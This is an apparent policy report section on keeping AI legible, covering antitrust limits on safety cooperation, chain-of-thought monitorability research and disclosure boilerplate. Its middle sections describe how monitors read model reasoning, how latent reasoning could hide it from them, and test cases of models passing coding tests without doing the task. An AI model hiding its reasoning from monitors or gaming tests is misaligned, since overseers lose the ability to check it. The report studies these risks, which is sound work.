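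The conditions that make an agreement safe under competition law also make it less effective, because a standard that firms are free to ignore does little to remove the advantage they can gain by making their AI systems harder to understand.

A government can avoid this antitrust problem by imposing the rule itself. Competitors can legally lobby together for a law, and a firm that obeys one has not made a deal with its rivals. Relying on informal government encouragement is riskier. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to prop up prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

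Australia's government announced in November that it will give its AI Standards legal force, with a new regulator and "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. The government has not yet published a draft law, and the announced duties don't include showing that anyone at the company understands its systems.

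### The proposed US exemption

American developers and officials disagree about whether existing antitrust law leaves companies enough room to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former federal enforcers, who mostly see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concern. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and thinks the companies want to keep challengers out, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

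OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also says the company needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Yet Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The exemption would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is legally much riskier than the cooperation Lehane described. A shared legibility standard falls between the two, and the more it delays releases, the more it probably resembles a coordinated slowdown.

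Even if officials reassure companies, customers and rivals can still bring their own antitrust suits. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the previous administration and did not replace them, as CEI, a free-market research group, complained. They opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to ProMarket. A March article in Lawfare argues that even a perceived risk can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

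Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a narrower exemption in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill and compares it to the 2015 law that let companies share information about cyber threats. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office, companies could share information and help each other against covered security risks, such as the theft or weaponization of American models. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal.

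NDTV Profit reports that the covered risks also include loss of control over AI systems. PolicyRisk, summarizing what appears to be the same bill, says that companies could agree to delay or limit AI as well as share information. Developers might then be able to defend a rule that agents' changes to a training pipeline must wait until people understand them, if they could show that the rule guards against loss of control. That would be hard to show for a rule meant to catch ordinary faults like the weakness in Welsh.

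Some supporters of an exemption want the public to get something in return. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring developers who use the exemption to release capable models for anyone to download, on a predictable schedule and after independent risk tests. Nobody seems to have proposed that developers keep their systems understandable in return, although Congress could as easily require them to let outsiders question their engineers.

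*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the exemption's backers had tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that they had succeeded, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable). Congress was still negotiating the bill's final text on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

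## The attempt to keep AI reasoning readable across the industry

Rival AI developers have proposed a narrow norm for themselves, that their models should keep doing long reasoning in text people can read. Researchers have measured part of what developers give up by following it, which is rare for efforts to keep AI understandable. The norm had an early test in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

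### Why models write their reasoning down

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this text an opportunity for oversight that could easily be lost. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing.

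Models write out their reasoning partly because of how they work. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input up through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token, a word or part of a word. Information can't travel back down the stack during that pass. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write an intermediate result and read it back in at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

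In the duplicates example, an engineer could at least search the agent's transcript for the reason behind the 0.83 threshold. If the agent had done the same reasoning without text, the engineer would have no record of it to search.

Some newer designs let a model reason without putting each step into words. Just before a transformer picks a token, it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its current state. A design with latent reasoning feeds this vector straight back into the first layer instead of turning it into a word. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has room for nearly 33,000. The model may not use most of that room, but if one vector can replace several words, the model needs fewer passes to reach an answer, and therefore less computing time.

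A developer that made this work could sell similar answers for less, and its rivals would then have to follow or charge more. Mint's *Caution*, a September 2026 opinion article, describes this as the start of a race. Developers do compete on the length of their models' output. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported in November that its new model beat its predecessor on a test of professional work while producing 22% fewer tokens, and OpenAI cut the price per token by 20%. Shorter output doesn't prove that reasoning has moved out of the text people can read, since a model may also be less wordy.

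### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In each evaluation, a monitor, usually another AI model, reads a model's chain of thought and tries to infer something about that model's behavior that the testers can check.

Intervention tests change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must determine from the model's reasoning whether the change affected the answer. Testers could tell the agent that another team uses a threshold of 0.83, then check whether the monitor detects that the agent relied on this. Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of several theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a measurable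 feature of the result, such as whether a coding model passed its tests without completing the task.

*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of true cases it flags by the share of clean cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of true cases and leaves alone 80% of clean ones scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it leaves no clean cases alone.

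In almost every setting, monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought worked much better than looking only at its actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions also helped, and a company would pay for that only when it wanted a closer look.

OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, with the largest using about 100 times the pretraining compute of the smallest, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax."

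Suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute per token and needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, while a small model uses 2 units per token but needs 8,000 tokens. The large model uses 10,000 units in total and the small one 16,000, so the developer needs 60% more compute to get the answer that is easier to monitor. With 16,000 units, the large model could have reasoned for longer and might have given a slightly better answer. OpenAI also uses the term for this loss of capability, which it found small relative to the improvement in monitorability.

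The result has limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, possibly by chance. The capability tests covered only math, science and coding. The comparison also ignored waiting time, and a customer who needs an answer in five seconds may not accept a small model that takes thirty.

Monitorability is also narrower than human legibility. Each test measures one aspect of the reasoning, and an AI monitor can pass it even if no person has understood the reasoning.

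### How large the tax could become

OpenAI's comparison includes only models that reason in text, so it doesn't show how much a developer would save by switching to models that reason in vectors. Delaney, Guest and Araujo are most concerned with that saving in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They see a coordination problem like the one in the earlier payoff table.

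The team also put the question informally to people who work on technical AI safety. The median respondent guessed that unreadable reasoning would be ten times as efficient as readable reasoning by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability. This is weak evidence because the sample was haphazard, the answers varied enormously, and the respondents were forecasting the performance of a technology that had not yet matched the best text-based models. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning that the tax could be far larger than OpenAI measured.

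If a developer spends 20% of its revenue on running its models, a tenfold gain in efficiency would save it 18% of revenue. Under the compliance condition from earlier, a fine of 3% would not deter that switch even if detection were certain. To be deterred, the developer would also have to expect to lose 15% of its sales or be ordered to withdraw the model.

Delaney and colleagues therefore base the choice of remedy on how large the tax is relative to what society gains from monitorable models. If the tax is small, a company gains little by breaking a voluntary agreement, so the agreement might last. A larger tax calls for domestic law, because companies will need a penalty to deter them. If the tax is so large that foreign developers could take the market by avoiding it, domestic law would only move the problem abroad, and governments would need an international agreement. If the tax exceeded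 the benefit, keeping the reasoning readable would no longer be worth it.

Nobody knows how large the tax is, so they also recommend steps that make sense whatever its size. Developers should publish monitorability results with each model. Governments should prepare ways to verify compliance before they have a rule to enforce. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor the newer designs in case developers adopt them anyway.

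### The norms the industry wrote

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), which the industry group released in January, recommends four norms. Developers should:

- develop and publish monitorability tests, and report the results for their own models once standard tests exist;
- avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice", because text that a model learns to write for an audience may stop matching its reasoning;
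- prefer designs that need text for long reasoning, until researchers have other methods that offer as much insight;
- use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and designs.

As an example of the last norm, the Forum says a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. This amounts to asking a firm to accept the monitorability tax.

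The second and third norms begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that several of its recommendations are "one consideration among many". One reason for this caution is that supervising a model's reasoning step by step might make the model safer but could require training the reasoning text. Another is that a flat agreement among competitors to avoid a cheaper design could conflict with competition law. But if a new design is cheaper, all else is not equal, so a developer can switch to it and still claim to have followed the norm. The brief sets no minimum score and names nobody to judge breaches.

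The first norm is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has partly followed it. In April 2026 it released most of the datasets from its test suite and the code for calculating the score, so other developers can run much the same tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

### A number for reasoning without text

An outsider checking the third norm needs a way to measure how much reasoning a design allows without text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, proposes a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can interpret, such as two written tokens.

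They measure length by counting the simple operations that must happen one after another. Multiplying four pairs of numbers takes one step, because the model can do all four at once. Adding up the four results takes two, because it can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. They break the model's calculation into a circuit of simple operations and count the operations along the longest path through it. Many circuits can do the same calculation, so they define depth as the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, but any working circuit gives an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limits range from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest.

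Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into something closer to a reporting standard. They work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives a rough formula, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ vector length + log₂ text length + 17)

Take a model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and room for 65,536 tokens of text. The logarithms are 12 and 16, so each layer contributes 48 + 16 + 17 = 81 steps, and one pass has a depth of 4,860. Now compare two versions of this model that each reason for 1,000 passes:

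| Design | What passes from one step to the next | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning | A written token | 4,860 |
| Latent reasoning | A vector | 4,860,000 |

Both models make 1,000 passes, but the first model's count restarts at every token because someone could read what it wrote, while the second model's count runs through all of them. A looped transformer, which repeats its layers several times before writing each token, falls in between. Four loops would give this model a depth of 19,440. Redwood Research found no openly available text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000.

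The measure suits a rule because an assessor can calculate it from the design and training plan before training starts. A developer that has already paid for training will be much less willing to change course. But the measure covers what a design permits, and a model can have low depth and still be hard to read. Redwood's version counts tokens as readable even if later training has turned them into gibberish. The measure can also be too strict. Redwood attributes the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, to a flaw in the definition, because the extra steps involve very little computation. A legal limit on depth would need exceptions for cases like this, and developers would argue over them.

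### What developers disclose

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* checks what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish against four indicators. Two are whether the chain of thought reads naturally and whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. The other two are how well a monitor detects problems and how much access to the chain of thought improves that detection. Each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, but no developer reports all four.

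So all four can be disclosed, although one company's test may be more expensive for another to run. The gaps make models hard to compare. If one developer reports how natural its models' reasoning sounds and another reports how often a monitor catches problems, a customer can't tell which model is easier to oversee, and neither firm gains much by improving. The audit also recommends giving third parties access to chains of thought. The Forum does not recommend making them public, because it fears that developers would tidy them up for readers. Giving an assessor confidential access would largely avoid that problem.

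### The norm meets GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack reported that the more detailed system card called the decrease "substantial" and showed lower scores at most output lengths. OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research but said it needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

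OpenAI did well on the Forum's first norm because it ran the tests and published an unflattering result on the day of release. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers for this kind of reporting.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the norm on design. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which summarizes that report, describes a method that processes the same request repeatedly, much as a looped transformer does. According to this summary, OpenAI says that it makes limited use of the method and has no plans to move fully to hidden reasoning. The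 summary also says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches. Redwood Research considers the cause of the decline unclear, though it thinks the public evidence fits a change to a deeper design.

Even if a change of design were confirmed, OpenAI would have a valid defense under norms that apply "all else equal". It could point out that Astra performs better than its predecessor and did better on alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits set for it. OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. The Forum's brief gives nobody the power to reject this defense, and OpenAI's only penalty was bad press.

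The company also incurred that penalty because it reported the decline. A developer that had run no tests would have had no drop to announce and would have avoided the headlines. If reporting stays voluntary, the firms with the worst results have the most reason to stop reporting. Requiring every frontier developer to run the same tests and publish the results would at least remove the advantage of not reporting.

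A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described what fuller reporting might involve. Companies would publish the range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The range would cover internal prototypes, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product on it. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false claims.

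Outside experts would also review the company's evidence on monitorability about every six months, see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability. In Astra's case, such reports could have shown whether the model was deeper than its predecessor. They would not have stopped the release, because the proposal includes no limit on depth and no penalty.

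The architecture may be only part of the problem. OpenAI's December 2025 study examined two large runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and found no meaningful loss of monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It relies on indirect indicators, including how well a model reasons without writing anything down. Some design changes improved this ability, but so did better pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also published in November, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring had weakened again in some tests of Astra's successor.

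If ordinary progress makes reasoning harder to monitor, developers could all avoid latent reasoning and still lose much of what the norm is meant to protect. To keep reasoning monitorable, they might then have to give up some of the gains from better pretraining, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than running a smaller model for longer.

Extra training might reduce the cost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It is not yet known whether this works on a frontier model or what it would cost. A developer that adopted it would also be training the chain of thought for a purpose other than better answers, which would go against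 the Forum's second norm.

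## How mandated documentation turns into boilerplate

Laws that try to keep AI systems understandable mostly require firms to document them. The EU AI Act requires technical files for regulators and public summaries of training data, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of software that screens job applicants. Firms often respond with boilerplate, text that satisfies a disclosure requirement but contains little specific to the case. They can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, and it lets them avoid most of the burden of making their systems understandable while appearing to accept it.

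### One decision, described twice

Suppose a regulator orders the developer in the earlier example to document how it removes duplicates from its training data. A lawyer might approve this entry:

> Training data undergoes industry-standard deduplication and quality filtering to support strong performance across languages.

The engineer in charge might have written this one instead (the figures are invented):

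> Since 3 March we have dropped one document from any pair with a similarity score above 0.83. An agent tried forty thresholds and kept the one with the best benchmark score. We know of no other reason for this threshold. This step removes 38% of Welsh pages and 11% of English pages. We have not tested how this affects the model's Welsh.

Both entries could be true, but the first was equally true before the agent rewrote the stage, and almost any other developer could use it unchanged. The second lets a reader guess why the next model is weak in Welsh. The developer's lawyer would probably remove it, because a customer who bought that model to serve Welsh speakers could use it in a legal claim.

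Real filings look more like the first entry. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that the EU AI Act requires, mentions deduplication once, in a list of steps "such as quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering". The form doesn't require developers to explain how they remove duplicates, because it is mainly for people with copyright or privacy claims.

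### Why the vague entry wins

As with the agent's log, an official can quickly check that a file has text under every required heading, but judging that text takes far more work. If the regulator checks only the headings, both entries pass, and a firm that spent a day testing thresholds gets no credit for it.

A firm's lawyers see little risk in wording that a regulator has accepted before or that copies the statute. A new, specific sentence is riskier because someone has to check it for accuracy, it may reveal something useful to a rival, and it may be used as evidence in a lawsuit. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and closely tracked the law's phrase "high-level summary".

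Once some wording has passed, the firm reuses it for its next model, law firms offer it to other clients, and software fills it in automatically. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades each EU training-data summary for transparency and usefulness. According to its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had graded six OpenAI summaries by early December 2026, including those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and all six got a C+ and a D+. The identical grades suggest that OpenAI kept answering in the same way, though they don't prove that the text was identical.

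AI removes most of the remaining work of writing documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues wrote model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and limits, for 42 models on the sharing site Hugging Face (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). Each card took about 40 minutes. At that rate, one person would have needed about 14 years of full-time work to write cards for the nearly 43,000 models on the site that had none. AI agents could now write them all quickly and cheaply.

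An agent could just as easily invent an entry as detailed as the engineer's. A long, specific file therefore no longer even shows that somebody spent time on it.

A documentation requirement can fail because a firm files nothing, files something uninformative, or files something nobody reads. Each failure needs its own remedy, since fining firms that don't file won't make the filed documents more informative, and better writing won't help if nobody reads them.

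### No document

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and must publish the results, including an impact ratio for each group. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

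Employers can't easily replace a ratio with boilerplate, but they can fail to publish it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examines how employers responded to the law. The researchers found 14 audit reports and 12 of the required notices among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

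A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, the law applies only if the tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can avoid being covered by giving that role to a manager. Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains.

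But the audits that employers did publish were mostly favorable, and Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were holding back unfavorable ones. An audit that reveals discrimination can attract lawsuits, while fines for a first violation start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). A lawyer might therefore advise an employer that breaking the law is less risky than publishing the audit.

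The risk of a fine was also low. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city agency had missed, while the agency had found one. If the agency's record was similar elsewhere, an employer in breach had about a 1 in 18 chance of being caught, which makes the expected first fine less than $30, though later fines are higher.

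The agency had particular trouble when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It relied on disclosures to identify employers, so it struggled to find those that disclosed nothing. To fix this, a regulator needs its own way to learn who is covered, such as a register of the tools' customers, and a fine larger than what an employer saves by not disclosing. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

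The EU's experience suggests that enforcement gets documents published. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose AI model (one that can do many distinct tasks) on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data, but the European Commission could not enforce this duty for the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an extensive search in January 2026 that found only five documents, one of them not labeled as a summary. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

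The Commission's powers began on August 2. The researchers' lab had found 39 summaries that week and 80 by early December. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that between those counts, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks. The number of models the lab listed without a summary also rose, from 20 in August to 46 in December, so part of the growth in filings comes from new models.

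### An empty document

Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five early documents on 242 criteria, such as whether an answer was clear or complete. They gave each criterion a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. The best summary, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

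The scores partly reflect how much each developer had to hide. Bria, which also scored well, trains only on licensed data, so it can fill in the form with little risk. A developer facing copyright suits over data collected from the web takes a much larger risk by naming its sources.

The big developers disclosed little when they did file. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives an average grade of about C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The form calls for the most relevant domain names that a developer's crawlers visited, but none of the developers named specific sites. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. In December, most of the large developers' grades were still Cs and Ds. The prospect of fines had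 probably led developers to file, but it had not led them to give specific details.

No law required model cards, yet they had similar gaps, so legal duties can't be the only cause. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card. Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords and found training sections in 74%, but limitations sections in only 17% and evaluation sections in 15%.

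The most popular models were more likely to list limitations and to include disclaimers when they did. Among the 100 most downloaded, 39% had a limitations section, and about 89% of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", compared with about 12% of all limitations sections. This fits the idea that concern about liability influences the wording, although popular models also had longer and more complete cards.

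Later cards still include little about how a model works. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 20% covered interpretability, the topic most closely related to whether people can understand a model.

Automated documentation can be useful. Only 639 of the cards in the 2022 sample mentioned environmental impact, and model-building software had apparently written 542 of those sections from a template. Liang and colleagues welcomed this because the software was tracking carbon emissions that developers would otherwise have ignored. Software can usefully report a quantity it has measured, but it can't usefully fill in the reason for a threshold if nobody has tested that reason.

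### A document no one reads

American companies have filed annual reports, known as 10-Ks, under detailed rules for decades. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* that between 1996 and 2013 these reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. They also contained more boilerplate and more text carried over from the year before.

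The study used a statistical method that groups words that often appear together into topics. Three of its 150 topics (fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors) accounted for nearly all of the added length. New accounting and securities rules explained most of the growth. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, warns against reading too much into any single result because the study takes a broad view. The study also doesn't show that investors would be better off without the rules, since a longer report may contain new facts among the padding.

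Other research suggests that these reports still contain useful information that investors overlook. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) describes a study by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago. The typical report grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017. Changes in a company's wording from one year to the next strongly predicted later moves in its share price, but the price barely reacted when the report came out.

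If investors with money at stake miss such changes, a regulator with hundreds of AI files will probably miss them too. One easy remedy is to require developers to mark what has changed in each new version since the last one. If the developer's agent had rewritten the deduplication stage but the entry for it was not marked as changed, a reader who knew of the rewrite would see at once that the file was out of date.

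AI can also reduce the work of reading documentation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to look for what companies had disclosed. The agents found more information, but people still had to review every item. If one model writes the documentation and another reads it, there may be no person who understands the system.

People are more likely to read a document if it helps them make a choice. After Liang and colleagues added their 42 model cards, weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that got no new card. The comparison covered only three weeks before and three weeks after, and a download doesn't prove that anyone read the card.

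Readers also need to be able to act on what they learn. Local Law 144 requires nothing further of an employer whose audit reveals a disparity, so an official who reads the audit closely can't use that law to make the employer fix the tool. A legibility mandate could instead name an official who must read certain entries and can order a firm to correct a problem.

### What keeps an entry specific

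*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, compares AI disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have made too little use of research on what makes disclosure effective. The AI filings also provide some evidence on this, starting with the questions on the form.

In the Astra summary, OpenAI gave its crawler's name as "GPTBot" and named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as the models on the market that had generated synthetic training data. But when asked for a summary of the most relevant domain names, it listed kinds of sites, such as technical repositories and government resources. The word "summary" gives a firm room to generalize, which would be easy to spot as evasion if the question had a short factual answer.

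Numbers are useful only if the form asks for enough precision. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. For text, that band is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a developer with 11 trillion tokens and one with 100 trillion would give the same answer. New York's bias audits contain exact ratios, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two employers could therefore publish ratios that measure different things.

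Filings can also leave questions blank, so a reader can't tell "no" from "not stated". Maynard, who compares the EU filings on a personal website, found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about data sources. The European Commission has a partial remedy for models released before August 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, a developer that can't supply a required fact about one of these models must say so and justify the gap. The same rule would be useful for design decisions, since "we do not know why the threshold is 0.83" is more informative than a blank.

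Comparing firms can push them to disclose more, at least for a while. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Every company assessed in both years published something new. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, alongside other measures, drives improvement.

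The average then fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to tougher questions and a different group of companies, but some developers also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing how much computing power it used for training. The big developers in the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little by reaching the top.

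A legal duty can have a stronger effect, though not always the intended one. In New York, some employers stopped using automated hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing its law on them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have protected applicants from biased tools, but it may also have removed some fair ones. A developer facing a demanding legibility rule could likewise go back to its old duplicates stage because it can explain that one.

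Random checks could catch invented reasons that better forms and public rankings will not. Suppose 20 of a file's 200 entries are false or empty, and an inspector picks 12 entries at random and demands the evidence behind each. The chance of picking at least one bad entry is 73%, above the 67% at which the fine in the earlier example began to deter. If the evidence exposes only half of the bad entries, the chance of catching one falls to just under 50%. The inspector would therefore have to test the stated reason, not just collect another document.

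The Commission sent its requests for training-data summaries to companies that had not published one, so a company that had published a vague summary faced little risk in that round.

Penalties for false statements discourage fabrication, but on their own they can make boilerplate worse. A statement that a company "may use" a filter can hardly be false, so it is safer to write than an engineer's specific entry about duplicate data, which makes several claims that could be wrong. The penalty therefore has to cover vagueness as well. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to an information request. A legislature could also limit the use of candid entries in private lawsuits, which would make them less risky to write but would deprive customers harmed by the system of evidence.

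## Government purchasing conditions

A government can also demand a specific, tested explanation of an AI system as a condition of buying it. It doesn't need a new law for this, and a supplier that fails to explain its system loses the sale.

### How a purchasing condition works

Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant that answers letters in English and Welsh. Its tender, the document inviting firms to bid, requires the supplier to be able to explain each stage of its training pipeline, keep the evidence for its explanations and let the agency question its engineers twice a year. Each bidder expects this to cost $2 million a year and adds that to its price. No bidder can win by skipping the work, because the agency would reject the bid. The agency therefore pays the legibility tax.

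The contract gives the agency the right to see the records and question the engineers. If no engineer can explain why the duplicates threshold is 0.83, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or count the failure against the firm in its next bid. These penalties mostly fall under L, the lost-sales term in the compliance condition given earlier.

A purchasing condition equalizes costs only among firms that want the contract. A developer that sells only to private companies doesn't have to meet the condition and saves the $2 million. A large developer can also decide that complying would cost more than it earns from government work. Suppose it has $10 billion in annual revenue and makes $30 million a year in profit from government work. If keeping its whole training pipeline understandable to people costs 2% of revenue, or $200 million a year, it is better off not bidding.

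A developer could provide clear logs, manuals and a special interface for the government alone. Making the training pipeline understandable just for the government would be hard, because the agency and every other customer use the same model. So agencies will probably get mostly documents and logs, which a developer can produce for one customer without changing how it builds its models.

### What US agencies must ask for

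The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued three main memoranda on AI, all signed by its director, Russell Vought. The first, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), binds agencies rather than suppliers. For high-impact AI, which broadly means AI that drives decisions affecting people's rights or safety, agencies must train staff, make sure people can intervene, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to National Law Review. An agency can waive a requirement but must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

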